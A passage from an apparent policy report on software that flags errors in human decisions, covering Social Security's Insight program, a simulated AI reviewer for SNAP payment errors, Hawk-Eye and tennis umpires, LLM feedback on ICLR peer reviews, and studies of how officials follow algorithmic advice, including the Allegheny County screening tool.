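These differences don't measure how much Insight contributed, because the analysts decided when to use it. The more careful ones may have been more willing to try a new tool, and an analyst may have skipped it on files that already looked difficult. Suppose the program had no effect, careful analysts had 10 percent of their cases sent back, and other analysts had 25 percent sent back. The two rates in the table would still appear if careful analysts handled 83 percent of the cases with Insight and 23 percent of the cases without it. A split that strong seems unlikely, but a weaker one would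 explain part of the gap.

The measures also have weaknesses. An analyst who accepts a false flag records an error that doesn't exist, which raises the first figure. The second depends on what the appeals officer or judge thought of the analyst's work. If the analyst and the reviewer both relied on Insight, they would agree more often even when the program was wrong. These problems are less likely to explain the time saved, but that figure, too, could reflect who chose to use the program and on which cases.

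All of this evidence comes from decisions that judges had already issued, and there is much less evidence about drafts. Hearing-level staff ran Insight 6,636 times between April and August 2018, counting repeated runs on the same draft separately. The agency recorded which flags came up most often, but it did not compare drafts written with and without the program or track whether the Appeals Council later sent the decisions back. The auditors therefore could not determine whether Insight had improved drafts or reduced remands.

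The agency missed a good opportunity to measure Insight's effect on remands. It introduced the software at five hearing sites in September 2017 and reached the last offices a year later, so it could have compared remand rates before and after the start date at the early sites and at offices still waiting. Choosing the early offices at random would have made the comparison nearly as strong as the one at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. When the auditors raised the question of remands, the agency replied that Insight could not guarantee a reduction, because many factors determine whether a case comes back. That is true, but a comparison group is the usual way to separate one factor's effect from the rest.

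The agency had spent more than $3.4 million on the program by then. The agency planned to start counting how often users changed a decision after a flag. Like the compliance rate at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, that count would measure how often staff accept flags, but not how often they are right to accept them.

### How accurate the flags were

In another study, the appeals office examined two of Insight's flags and found a precision (the share of flags that are correct) above 86 percent. Precision does not measure how many errors Insight missed.

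Users' opinions were more mixed. Of the 274 survey respondents who had used Insight, 219 found its flags accurate and 55, or 20 percent, did not. Each person gave one overall answer, so the 20 percent doesn't measure the share of flags that were false. Nearly three-quarters of users called the flags useful, but 49 people commented that the flags were not material to their review, and immaterial flags take time to read even when they are correct.

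Precision bears directly on how much freedom to leave the adjudicator. Write p for precision, so that there are (1 − p)/p false flags for every true one. With a and b again the chances that the adjudicator accepts a true flag and a false one, the earlier condition for binding correction to produce fewer errors than freedom to dismiss becomes

1 − a > ((1 − p)/p)(1 − b)

At 86 percent precision, there are about 16 false flags for every 100 true ones. If staff accept 80 percent of true flags and 20 percent of false ones, they wrongly dismiss 20 true flags and correctly dismiss about 13 false ones, so binding correction does better. If they accept 90 percent of true flags, they wrongly dismiss only 10, and freedom to dismiss does better. These acceptance rates are invented because the agency had no measured ones. Without measured rates, a precision of 86 percent is not enough to choose between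 the two policies.

The figure may also be too high for drafts. The two flags were a small part of a set of about 30, and the office was working with issued decisions, many under appeal, where errors are probably more common than in ordinary drafts. Precision falls when errors are rarer, even with the same program. For example, a check that catches 70 percent of errors and wrongly flags 3 percent of sound decisions would raise 140 true flags and 24 false ones among 1,000 decisions with 200 errors, a precision of 85 percent. Among 1,000 drafts with only 50 errors, it would raise 35 true flags and about 29 false ones, a precision of 55 percent.

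A more basic obstacle to making Insight's flags binding is that the program doesn't supply a correction for the adjudicator to adopt. An agency could require some change to the flagged passage, but a judge who had properly used the higher age category would then have to alter a sound decision. An agency using a program like Insight would do better to require adjudicators to either fix the problem or explain the passage. One sentence on why the judge used the higher age category would answer the flag and improve the decision.

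The auditors also found that specialists in the appeals office had written and checked the flags, but the agency's policy office, which is responsible for keeping disability policy consistent, had not reviewed them. Staff who dismissed a flag might therefore have been disagreeing with the appeals office's reading of a policy rather than the policy itself. The agency accepted the recommendation that the policy office review the flags. It also agreed to develop measures of whether Insight was meeting its goals and to decide whether appeals analysts should have to use it.

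### Insight after the audit

Glaze and colleagues wrote in 2022 that staff at both levels were using Insight and that the agency's internal studies associated it with better work, including more corrections during drafting. They also acknowledged that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy and remands had been limited. The January 2024 inventory still listed it as software for hearing and appeals adjudicators. The metadata on a copy of the data catalogue entry, *INSIGHT*, was updated in March 2025, but the agency last modified the underlying record in 2020. GovCIO Media & Research's *SSA Cuts Wait Times, Claims Backlog Through Tech Modernization* covers the agency's AI plans in 2026 without mentioning Insight, but this is weak evidence about whether the software is still in use. These sources don't establish whether writers must still run the program, on which decisions, or how often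 they change a draft because of it.

The agency's short Decision Notice, introduced in October 2026, affects the same group of decisions for which Insight was once compulsory. According to El Cronista, the notice states that the decision is fully favorable, when the disability began and why the agency found the claimant disabled. Software could still compare the start date with the case record, but it would have to read the separate worksheet to trace the reasoning through the five steps.

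That might make checking easier if the worksheet stores each finding in its own field, since a program could read the findings directly instead of extracting them from prose. But if the worksheet holds brief notes, there may be too little reasoning to test. Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Redesigns Fully Favorable Disability Hearing Decisions* (2026) adds that the announcement did not specify which types of decision the change covers. Neither report mentions Insight.

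The Social Security Administration already had a shorter form of decision for some approved claims. The regulation reproduced by J. J. Keller lets a judge announce a fully favorable decision at the hearing and enter it into the record. Most of the reasoning in those cases was never in the written notice either, though the agency's template for that notice tells claimants they can ask for a record of the oral decision.

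### A simulation of flags on food-assistance cases

A program could also read the documents behind a decision. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. State agencies decide which households are eligible and how much they receive. In the proposed system, a large language model would read the case file after a caseworker makes a preliminary decision and before the state pays any benefits. It would flag discrepancies, such as wages in the computer system that don't match a pay stub, for an experienced reviewer to check.

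States have a strong financial reason to try something like this. The federal government has historically paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under H.R. 1, a 2025 budget law, a state with a payment error rate of 6 percent or higher must pay at least 5 percent of its benefit costs starting in October 2027, and a larger share at higher error rates. Some states could owe more than a billion dollars a year. By October 2026, a Senate committee had reported a farm bill that would delay the start.

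The payment error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together, so correcting a $100 underpayment lowers a state's rate as much as correcting a $100 overpayment. But the sample behind the rate covers only households that receive benefits. It excludes families that the state wrongly turned away, so the penalty gives the state no direct reason to look for those mistakes. A state could lower its rate by refusing doubtful cases. As at Social Security, the extra checking goes first to people who are about to receive money.

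The simulation compares three ways to use reviewers' time:

- *Risk-ranked review* uses a statistical model to put the cases most likely to contain an error first. The model doesn't indicate where the error is, so reviewers search one or more categories of each case, such as earned income or housing costs.
- *AI flags* send reviewers straight to a specific discrepancy in any case.
- *Combined review* has reviewers check all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases that have no flags.

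Chohlas-Wood simulated the flags instead of having an AI system read the files. He generated them from SNAP cases from fiscal year 2024 in which state auditors had already identified the errors. He assumed that AI could detect mistakes that leave a trace in the file, such as faulty arithmetic or information that the caseworker ignored, but not income that the applicant never reported. Each detectable error had an 80 percent chance of producing a flag, and he added enough false flags that 80 percent of all flags were correct. In the simulation, checking a flag took 5 minutes, and when the flag was correct the reviewer had an 80 percent chance of getting the error fixed. An ordinary search took 10 minutes per category and had a 50 percent chance of correcting any errors in that category.

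In the data, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) started with error rates of 6 percent or higher. Combined review brought 26 of them below that threshold, risk-ranked review 25, and AI flags alone 19. In the 25 jurisdictions where both combined and risk-ranked review succeeded, risk-ranked review cost about seven times as much as combined review at the median. Flags alone could quickly bring California under the threshold, but not Massachusetts, which was still above 6 percent when there were no more errors the flags could detect.

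### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Much of the cost advantage follows from the assumed speed and success of each kind of check. Under these assumptions, a reviewer can check 12 flags an hour, of which about 9.6 are correct, and fix about 7.7 errors. A reviewer without flags can search six categories an hour. If one category in five contained an error (an invented figure), that reviewer would clear the errors from only 0.6 categories an hour. Chohlas-Wood tested the assumptions by changing them one at a time.

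| Assumption | Median cost of risk-ranked review relative to combined review |
|---|---|
| Main assumptions | about 7 times |
| A flag takes 10 minutes to check instead of 5 | 4.2 times |
| An ordinary search takes 5 minutes per category instead of 10 | 3.5 times |
| The risk model knows exactly which cases contain errors | 3.0 times |
| An ordinary search succeeds 80% of the time instead of 50% | 2.8 times |

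Combined review stays cheaper throughout, but the simulated time for an ordinary search seems too long. The simulation allows 20 minutes to check earned and unearned income, while the study describes a state in which experienced caseworkers checked both in under 5 minutes. Halving the time per category halved the cost ratio, and if that pattern continued down to 2.5 minutes per category, risk-ranked review would cost less than twice as much as combined review. The true ratio could be higher or lower, because quick searches might miss more errors and reviewers might need less than 5 minutes for a flag. The costs exclude building the AI system and connecting it to the state's computers.

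A state facing a penalty may care more about whether it can get below 6 percent, since reviewers generally cost far less than even the smallest penalty. That depends heavily on which kinds of error the AI can detect. With the original list of detectable errors, flags alone brought 19 of the 27 jurisdictions below the threshold. A narrower list lowered that number to 14, and a broader list that included unreported income raised it to all 27. Catching every error on the original list raised it only to 21. A state would therefore gain more from giving the program new sources of information, such as wage records, than from making it read the existing file more reliably.

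Reviewers can also miss errors when they check only the flagged point in a case, as they do in the main version of combined review. This is partly why the District of Columbia stayed above the threshold. It had to remove about 57 percent of its error dollars, and combined review removed 55 percent. In an alternative version, reviewers also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases, and all 27 jurisdictions got below 6 percent, though usually at a higher cost.

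Reviewers in the simulation handle false flags better than research on automation bias would suggest. A false flag wastes 5 minutes, but no reviewer accepts one and spoils a correct payment, so b in the earlier formula is zero. This assumption matters for the choice between freedom to dismiss and binding correction. For every 100 correct flags there are 25 false ones. Reviewers who are free to dismiss flags leave 20 of the true errors uncorrected. A rule that forced them to act on every flag could fix those 20 but would spoil 25 correct payments, so freedom to dismiss results in 5 fewer wrong payments. If reviewers wrongly accepted 5 of the 25 false flags, the two approaches would result in the same number of wrong payments. Chohlas-Wood did not separately vary the share of flags that are false, and a pilot would need to measure both that share and what reviewers do with false flags.

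A false flag can hurt an applicant even if the reviewer eventually dismisses it. A reviewer who can't resolve a discrepancy from the file may ask the household for more documents, delaying its benefits. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that the simulation does not measure such delays, or whether flags would prevent wrongful denials.

Federal law also limits how much of these decisions a state could hand to software. The state employees who certify households for SNAP must work under merit-system standards, civil service rules meant to keep political favor out of hiring and firing. The proposed system fits this requirement fairly well, because a reviewer must confirm each error and then return the case to the original caseworker to correct. A system that changed the benefit by itself would be much harder to reconcile with the requirement. The simulation assumes that the caseworker always makes the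 correction once the reviewer has confirmed the error, so a state adopting the system would still have to decide what happens when the caseworker thinks the reviewer is wrong.

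## How people change when a machine checks their work: tennis umpires and conference reviewers

The food-assistance simulation assumed that caseworkers would keep making the same mistakes after a program started checking their cases. People who know a machine will check their work may instead become more careful, less careful, or careful about different things. Two field studies measured how people responded. One followed tennis umpires, whose calls a camera system could reverse. The other followed reviewers of scientific papers, who could ignore a language model's comments on their reviews.

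### How Hawk-Eye checks a call

In professional tennis, line umpires call whether a ball landed in or out, and a chair umpire oversees the match and can overrule them. In March 2006 the men's tour began letting players challenge a call and have Hawk-Eye settle it. Hawk-Eye uses six to ten linked cameras to reconstruct the ball's path, and a stadium screen shows the crowd where the ball landed. If Hawk-Eye's result differs from the umpires' call, it replaces the call. The correction is binding, but it applies only to calls that a player challenges. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only when it failed.

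*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares umpires' initial calls with and without this review. The working paper first appeared in 2024 as *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*. The researchers revised it heavily in November 2026 and weakened one of its main claims.

The comparison was possible because Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players were allowed to challenge calls. The researchers had data from 109 men's singles matches at seven tournaments without challenges and 589 matches at 28 tournaments with them. The recordings did not include the umpires' calls, so the researchers inferred them. For example, if a ball landed out but the player who hit it won the point, the umpires must have treated it as in. Records of challenges showed which calls Hawk-Eye had reversed, and the researchers watched video of 43 matches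 to test their method.

What counts as an error is much clearer in tennis than in most legal work. A ball is 67 mm wide, and Hawk-Eye's reported average error is 3.6 mm. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, the reviewing attorneys and the court often disagreed about whether a decision contained an error. A line call is therefore more like a judge's finding on a claimant's insured date than a judge's view of a doctor's opinion.

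### The overall mistake rate

Before players could challenge calls, umpires were wrong on 0.61 percent of all bounces, but on 13.9 percent of those within 100 mm of the line and 33 percent of those within 20 mm. With challenges, the mistake rate within 100 mm was 1.1 percentage points lower, after the researchers adjusted for the ball's position and speed and for features of the match. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024), a summary of the first version, reported that umpires had become more accurate overall. The 2026 version no longer supports that claim, because the 1.1-point drop has a standard error of 0.8 points and could be due to chance. The estimated drop was larger for shots after the serve, at 2.3 points, but it is also uncertain.

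The figures are more useful for judging whether people take less care when they expect a machine to catch their mistakes. Given the standard error, the umpires' mistake rate is unlikely to have risen by more than about half a point. This should partly reassure an agency worried that its writers will leave more errors in their drafts. But Hawk-Eye corrects umpires in front of a stadium and a television audience, while a decision writer sees a flag alone at a desk, so the writer has less to fear from a mistake and may relax more.

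### A shift from one mistake to the other

Once players could challenge calls, umpires judging balls near the line more often called a ball in when it had landed out, and less often called a ball out when it had landed in.

| Where the ball landed | Possible mistake | Change in mistake rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 mm outside the line | wrong "in" call | +8.6 points | −0.1 to +16.3 |
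| Up to 20 mm inside | wrong "out" call | −4.1 points | −11.4 to +4.0 |
| 20 to 40 mm inside | wrong "out" call | −7.7 points | −13.6 to −1.3 |

If the same number of balls landed in each band, the extra wrong "in" calls would offset most of the drop in wrong "out" calls. The total number of wrong calls would hardly change, but different players would lose points because of them.

Almog and colleagues attribute the shift to what happens after a reversal. If a player successfully challenges a wrong "in" call during a rally, the point is over. A wrong "out" call is harder to correct because it has already stopped play. The chair umpire must decide whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and then either award the point or have the players replay it. Either choice can start a new argument. An unsure umpire can avoid this by calling the ball in.

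The evidence for the shift is good but not conclusive. Nobody randomly assigned tournaments to adopt challenges, so the two groups of matches may have differed in other ways. The researchers measured the shift as the gap between the change just outside the line and the average change in the two bands inside it. This gap was 14.5 points in the full data. When they compared only events observed both with and without challenges, the gap was 10.2 points, which could be due to chance.

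A comparison within matches avoids that problem. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, umpires called more close balls in for the rest of the match. The increase was 11.5 points larger than after a challenge that confirmed an "out" call, so umpires seem to react to the reversal and not just to the challenge.

### The psychological cost of being overruled

The 2024 version also tried to estimate how much umpires dislike being overruled. In its model, an umpire has limited attention and gets a payoff of 1 for a correct call and 0 for a mistake that nobody challenges. The payoff for a mistake that Hawk-Eye reverses is 1 + c. The umpire gets the 1 because the right call stands in the end. The other term, c, is zero or negative and represents the psychological cost of the reversal. If players challenge a share η of these mistakes, the expected payoff from making one is

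η(1 + c)

When c is 0, the umpire doesn't mind being overruled. When c is −1, a reversed mistake feels as bad as one nobody caught, and below −1 the umpire would prefer the mistake to go unnoticed.

The model has a separate value of c for each kind of mistake, and the umpires' choices narrow down which pairs of values are possible. For balls within 20 mm of the line, if c is −1 for a wrong "in" call, it must be between −1 and about −3 for a wrong "out" call, which would make having an "out" call reversed between one and about three times as bad for the umpire as having an "in" call reversed.

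These values come from the umpires' calls, not their reported feelings, and another motive could produce the same calls. An umpire who cares only about fairness might also call a doubtful ball in, because a challenge can fully correct a wrong "in" call but can't restart a rally stopped by a wrong "out" call. The 2026 version drops the model and claims only that the pattern is consistent with umpires trying to avoid the more contentious reversal.

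The difference between these motives matters for legal decisions. If adjudicators mainly want to avoid embarrassment, an agency could reduce the effect by keeping flags private. But private flags would not change the behavior of adjudicators who lean toward mistakes that can be fixed later. In disability cases, that mistake is often a wrongful denial, because the claimant can appeal it. An adjudicator could deny a doubtful claim and leave a disabled person waiting months for the correction.

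### Would adjudicators avoid the errors that get flagged?

In tennis matches with challenges, umpires shifted toward wrong "in" calls, even though Hawk-Eye corrected 33.8 percent of those and only 21.6 percent of wrong "out" calls. They apparently did so because correcting a wrong "in" call caused less trouble. These results don't quite fit the idea that officials learn to avoid the errors a machine flags and make more of the errors it doesn't.

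In 2026 Major League Baseball introduced a system that lets players challenge an umpire's ball and strike calls. Almog and colleagues report findings from two studies of umpires. *Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos, Newberry and colleagues, 2026) finds that umpires can change how they call pitches during a game when challenges put more pressure on one kind of call than the other. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) finds that umpires briefly adjust their calls on borderline pitches after a reversal. If these adjustments fade quickly, a single flag may have little lasting effect on an official, while repeated flags against one kind of outcome may have more.

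Social Security created that kind of imbalance when it first made Insight compulsory, because the rule covered only grants. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 borderline claims, judges wrongly grant 100 and wrongly deny 100. After the agency starts checking grants, the judges become more cautious, wrongly granting 60 and wrongly denying 140. The total is still 200, but the program can find 40 percent fewer errors. An office that judged the program by its flags would wrongly conclude that judges were making fewer errors. An office could test for this problem by comparing the share of claims granted before and after the check begins, and by reviewing a random sample of both grants and denials.

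The 2026 version of the tennis study calculates how much such a shift can change the value of review. When both mistakes are equally harmful and corrections are free, review is worth about 32 percent more than it would be if umpires kept making the same calls. When a wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, the change in umpires' behavior makes review worth less. An agency would similarly need to weigh the harm of wrongful grants against that of wrongful denials before it could tell whether a lower error rate was an improvement.

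Umpires and adjudicators may also treat parties differently depending on how much trouble they can cause. The 2024 version examined matches between players who had ranked in the world's top ten and players who had not. For balls within 20 mm of the line, umpires' rate of "in" calls rose by 4.3 points when the top-ten player hit the ball and by 2.2 points when the other player did. The top-ten players mostly gained from fewer wrong "out" calls against them, while the others gained from more wrong "in" calls in their favor. The study found no strong evidence that either group benefited more overall. The comparable risk in a hearing office is that an adjudicator takes more care to avoid errors that a claimant with a lawyer would contest.

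Tennis differs from adjudication in ways that limit how far these findings apply. An umpire decides in an instant and gives no reasons, while a judge can reread the file and explain a close decision. Hawk-Eye is also almost always right, and Almog and colleagues think their results are most likely to apply where the reviewing system is highly accurate. An official who receives many false flags can reasonably blame the program for a disagreement, so a flag would be less embarrassing and would probably have less influence.

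Some tournaments have since stopped using line umpires. Fendrich (2025), in *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system*, reports that the All England Club replaced its line judges with an electronic system in 2025. During one match on Centre Court, someone accidentally switched the system off for three points. An agency that relied on a program to catch errors would need to make sure staff noticed when it stopped working, because an absence of flags could mean either that the program had found no errors or that it was off.

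### Optional comments at a machine-learning conference

The second study looks at work that requires much more judgment. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is a large machine-learning conference that assigns about four reviewers to each submission. Reviewers summarize the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, ask questions and give scores. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested a program that commented on these reviews while reviewers could still edit them and before the papers' authors could read them.

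The program looked for three problems: vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It received the text of the paper and the review but not the reviewer's scores. Each set of comments went through five steps, all of which used Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.5:

- Two copies of the model separately drafted comments on the review.
- A third combined the two sets.
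- A fourth checked the comments for accuracy and clarity and removed trivial ones.
- A fifth matched each comment with the passage it concerned.

Automated tests then checked that the comments were constructive, addressed the reviewer, did more than repeat the review and had the right format. If a set of comments failed, the program started again, and after a second failure the reviewer received nothing. Accuracy depended on the fourth step, because these tests did not check whether a comment was right about the paper.

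One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?", referring to a family of language models. The program pointed out that the paper appeared to give results for Llama 2 and asked whether they answered the question. The reviewer then changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. This comment was much like a flag from Insight, because the reviewer could check it against the paper. Such comments were rare because the program had to be certain of a misunderstanding and quote the passage that proved it. It mostly asked reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific.

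### How many reviewers revised

The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of each paper's reviews were eligible for comments. This made 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews eligible. The program posted comments on 18,946 of them, usually three or four per review, about an hour after the reviewer submitted it. Of the other eligible reviews, 2,692 needed no comments and 829 had comments that failed the tests.

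Among reviewers who received comments, 26.6 percent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 percent of reviewers the researchers had not selected. This comparison slightly overstates the effect, because the first figure leaves out selected reviews that the program considered good enough already. Even if none of those reviewers had made changes, 22.4 percent of everyone selected would have revised, still 13 points more than in the comparison group. The comments led many people to revise, although nearly three-quarters of those who received them did not.

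Reviewers who revised used only some of the advice. The researchers estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 of the 69,836 comments, or fewer than one in five. To count the adopted comments, they used the same model that had written them, after testing its judgments.

The adoption rate doesn't show how well reviewers used their freedom, because nobody determined which comments were correct. The study measured how often reviewers accepted comments overall, but not the separate rates for true flags (a) and false flags (b) used in the earlier formula.

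Reviewers who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to revise than those who submitted close to it. They may have been more conscientious, but they also had more time. An agency that wants staff to consider flags seriously may need to run the program earlier or allow time for changes.

### Whether the revisions were better

Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these pairs from reviews that had received three or four comments and whose writers had adopted more than 60 percent of those comments. The result shows that reviewers who took most of the advice usually improved their reviews, but not how much the average review improved.

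Revised reviews may also have looked better to raters partly because they were longer. Reviewers who revised after receiving comments added an average of 80 words, and a randomized trial presented at the Peer Review Congress found that people who evaluate reviews are biased toward longer ones.

Another example shows why longer reasons are not always better. A reviewer had criticized a paper for testing its method on too few visual tasks. The program suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. The authors then had something specific to answer, but the added text didn't reflect any further thinking by the reviewer. In a disability decision, a judge could answer a flag for missing reasons by adding a sentence the program supplied. The decision might then survive an appeal more easily, even if the judge had never considered the point. A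 program that identifies the gap without offering wording, as Insight does, makes this harder.

### The effect on paper decisions

The comments led to somewhat longer exchanges between authors and reviewers. Authors' replies to the selected reviews were 6 percent longer, and reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5 percent longer. Reviewers in the selected group were also slightly more likely to change a score before the authors replied (8.1 percent compared with 7.5 percent), but average scores did not change significantly.

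The conference accepted 32.3 percent of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8 percent of papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. With about 7,700 papers in the first group and 3,850 in the second, chance could move the difference by roughly 1.8 points in either direction. The result is therefore consistent with a small increase in acceptances, but a large change is unlikely.

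A small effect is unsurprising, because the program tried to make reviewers explain their criticisms better, not change their opinion of the paper, and the reviewers only advised the people who made the final decision. A change in the acceptance rate also would not show whether the conference had chosen better papers. Thakkar and colleagues cite an experiment at another machine-learning conference in 2014, in which two independent committees disagreed on about a quarter of acceptance decisions. An agency would have the same difficulty telling whether its disability decisions had improved.

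For an agency, the conference results are better evidence of how AI comments might affect the reasons judges give than of how they might affect outcomes. Optional comments that led judges to explain themselves could reduce remands for inadequate explanation, such as those at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, without changing who received benefits. That would depend on judges having time to respond to the comments, which many reviewers near the deadline may not have had.

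### Binding correction compared with optional comments

Hawk-Eye could overrule umpires because where a ball lands is a matter of fact, and the cameras measure it better than people do. There was no comparable reason to trust the conference program on whether a criticism was too vague, and the organizers left that decision to the reviewer. This difference supports stricter rules for factual flags, such as a wrong date of birth, than for flags on an adjudicator's reasoning. But the umpires' experience shows that even highly accurate correction of facts can change the decisions people make before the machine intervenes.

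The conference experiment measured how reviewers responded to comments they had received. Unlike the tennis study, it could not detect changes caused by expecting a check. The organizers had announced the program publicly in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues), and both groups wrote their first versions before any comments arrived. If the prospect of comments made reviewers more or less careful, it would have affected both groups equally and not shown up in the comparison.

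An agency testing error-flagging software could measure both if it introduced the software at hearing offices in random order, told their staff in advance, and saved each draft before the software checked it. The agency could then compare these first drafts across offices to see whether writers and judges had begun making more, fewer or different errors, and compare each first draft with the issued decision to see what they did with the flags.

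## When the machine's advice is wrong: Dutch civil servants and child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

An official who is free to dismiss a machine's advice may still follow it when it is wrong. The tennis and conference studies reveal little about how often this happens, because Hawk-Eye was almost always right and nobody established which of the conference program's comments were correct. Research on public officials comes closer to measuring it, but most of that research concerns scores and recommendations that officials see before they decide. These are harder to check than a flag on a finished draft, because a flag points to a passage that the adjudicator can reread, while a risk score of, say, 17 out of 20 does not.

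### Three experiments in the Netherlands

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group made up of civil servants. Each participant made a decision about the employment of school teachers, using a prediction of the teachers' performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

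If people defer to machines in particular, those given the algorithm's prediction should have followed it more often than the others, but they did not in any of the three experiments. The third was large enough to detect a big difference. If half of the civil servants followed the advice and each version went to half the group, chance would move the gap by only about 5 percentage points in either direction.

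This test defines automation bias more narrowly than the aviation research did, counting only how much more people follow an algorithm than a human expert. If 60 percent of participants followed a wrong prediction from an algorithm and 60 percent followed the same prediction from an expert, the experiment would find no automation bias, although most people had accepted the mistake. The actual result suggests that attributing a flag to a human reviewer instead of a program would change little, but it doesn't show how many wrong flags adjudicators would accept.

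A newer experiment did find a difference between advice labelled as coming from AI and advice labelled as coming from a person. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts a piece of student work with a deliberately inaccurate score and measured how far each expert's revised mark was from an objective rating. When the score was too harsh, this distance was 22 percent larger if the score was attributed to AI instead of a person. The label made no clear difference when the score was too lenient.

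The 22 percent is the increase in the size of the remaining error, not in the number of experts misled. A mark that would have been 5 points off under the human label would be about 6.1 points off under the AI label. If adjudicators behaved the same way, an agency would need to worry most about wrong flags that push a decision against the claimant.

### Following advice that confirms a stereotype

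The second Dutch experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow the prediction when it forecast poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. This is selective adherence, or following advice mainly when it agrees with one's existing beliefs. It occurred with both human and algorithmic advice, with no significant difference between the two.

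An agency that measured only the average acceptance rate would miss this. Suppose half of all false flags concern claimants from one ethnic group, and adjudicators accept 30 percent of those but only 10 percent of the rest. The overall rate is 20 percent, as in the first example in this report, but adjudicators wrongly change three times as many sound decisions in the first group. This could happen even if the program were equally accurate for everyone.

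The civil servants in the third experiment did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible, but they had no data on civil servants from before the scandal for comparison. Officials may always have behaved differently from the earlier participants, or may have guessed what the experiment was testing. The evidence for selective adherence is therefore weaker than the evidence that people treated algorithmic and human advice alike, which held in all three experiments.

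Dutch police officers also seem to prefer advice they agree with. *'Just like I thought'* tested a realistic mock predictive-policing system on officers, who trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. An officer who ignores advice that feels wrong may catch a software fault, but will also ignore correct advice that could have overcome a prejudice.

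Flags on draft decisions are especially likely to meet this kind of resistance, because every flag marks a possible error in something the adjudicator has written or is about to sign. An adjudicator who follows only advice that fits their existing view would dismiss many correct flags along with false ones.

### The software fault in Allegheny County

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, responded to risk scores that were sometimes wrong because of a software fault. The fault made it possible to study how officials behave when a child may be in danger, which experiments with invented cases can't show.

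The hotline's screeners decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For each child involved in a call, one statistical model estimates the chance that the county will later remove the child from home, and another estimates the chance of another call about the child. The tool displays the highest score, on a scale from 1 to 20, that either model gives any of the children.

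If any child's removal score was 18 or higher, the tool labeled the call a "mandatory screen-in". A screener could still close the call without an investigation if a supervisor approved. In the terms used earlier, this was a second person's approval, not binding correction.

The fault was in the database queries that supplied the models. Some queries returned zero when the county's records contained a different value, so a family's past contact with child welfare could be missing from the calculation. De-Arteaga and her colleagues later recalculated the inputs, ran the models again and compared the new scores with those the screeners had seen. Most of the new scores matched the originals or were close to them. The researchers excluded calls with no score, calls the law required the county to investigate, and calls about families with an open investigation. That left 11,802 calls from January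 2015 to December 2017, a period that began before the county introduced the tool.

A correct score in this study is the one the models would have produced with the right inputs. It could still be a poor prediction for a particular child.

### How often screeners departed from wrong scores

| Calls | Share that screeners sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All calls labeled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls labeled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
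| Displayed score of 11 to 15, lower than the correct score | almost 60% |
| Other calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | about 30% |

Screeners and their supervisors closed 34 percent of all mandatory calls and 43 percent of those with a mistaken label. They closed calls with mistaken labels more often than calls with correct ones, but more than half of the mistaken labels still led to an investigation. In the earlier formula, these rates would put *a* slightly above 0.66 and *b* at 0.57. With *a* at 0.66, the error rate in the first hypothetical set of drafts would be about 15 percent, slightly worse than the 14 percent under binding correction.

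That calculation overstates the screeners' mistakes. An investigation can be justified even when the correct score was below 18, because risk is only one of several considerations. The county investigated about 45 percent of all calls before and after it introduced the tool.

The screeners did much better when the score was too low. They investigated those calls about twice as often as others with similar displayed scores. Among calls that should have had the mandatory label, the investigation rate stayed about the same whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. There was no such clear pattern for scores that were too high, outside the top band. Screeners may have looked harder for missed danger than for false alarms because overlooking a child at risk can do more harm than an unnecessary visit.

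The screeners had not simply ignored the tool. For calls whose correct score would have triggered the label, the investigation rate rose from 58 percent before the tool to 71 percent afterwards. Puzzlingly, the rate apparently also rose for calls with falsely low scores. Screeners may have learned from the tool which parts of a family's history to look for, and then found them without its help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports similar imitation in its experiments and warns that people may also absorb an algorithm's biases and weaknesses.

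The investigations suggest that screeners were often right to depart from low scores. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers accepted more than half of the families for services when the score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. Calls that screeners closed weren't investigated, so we can't tell from the study how many children they missed.

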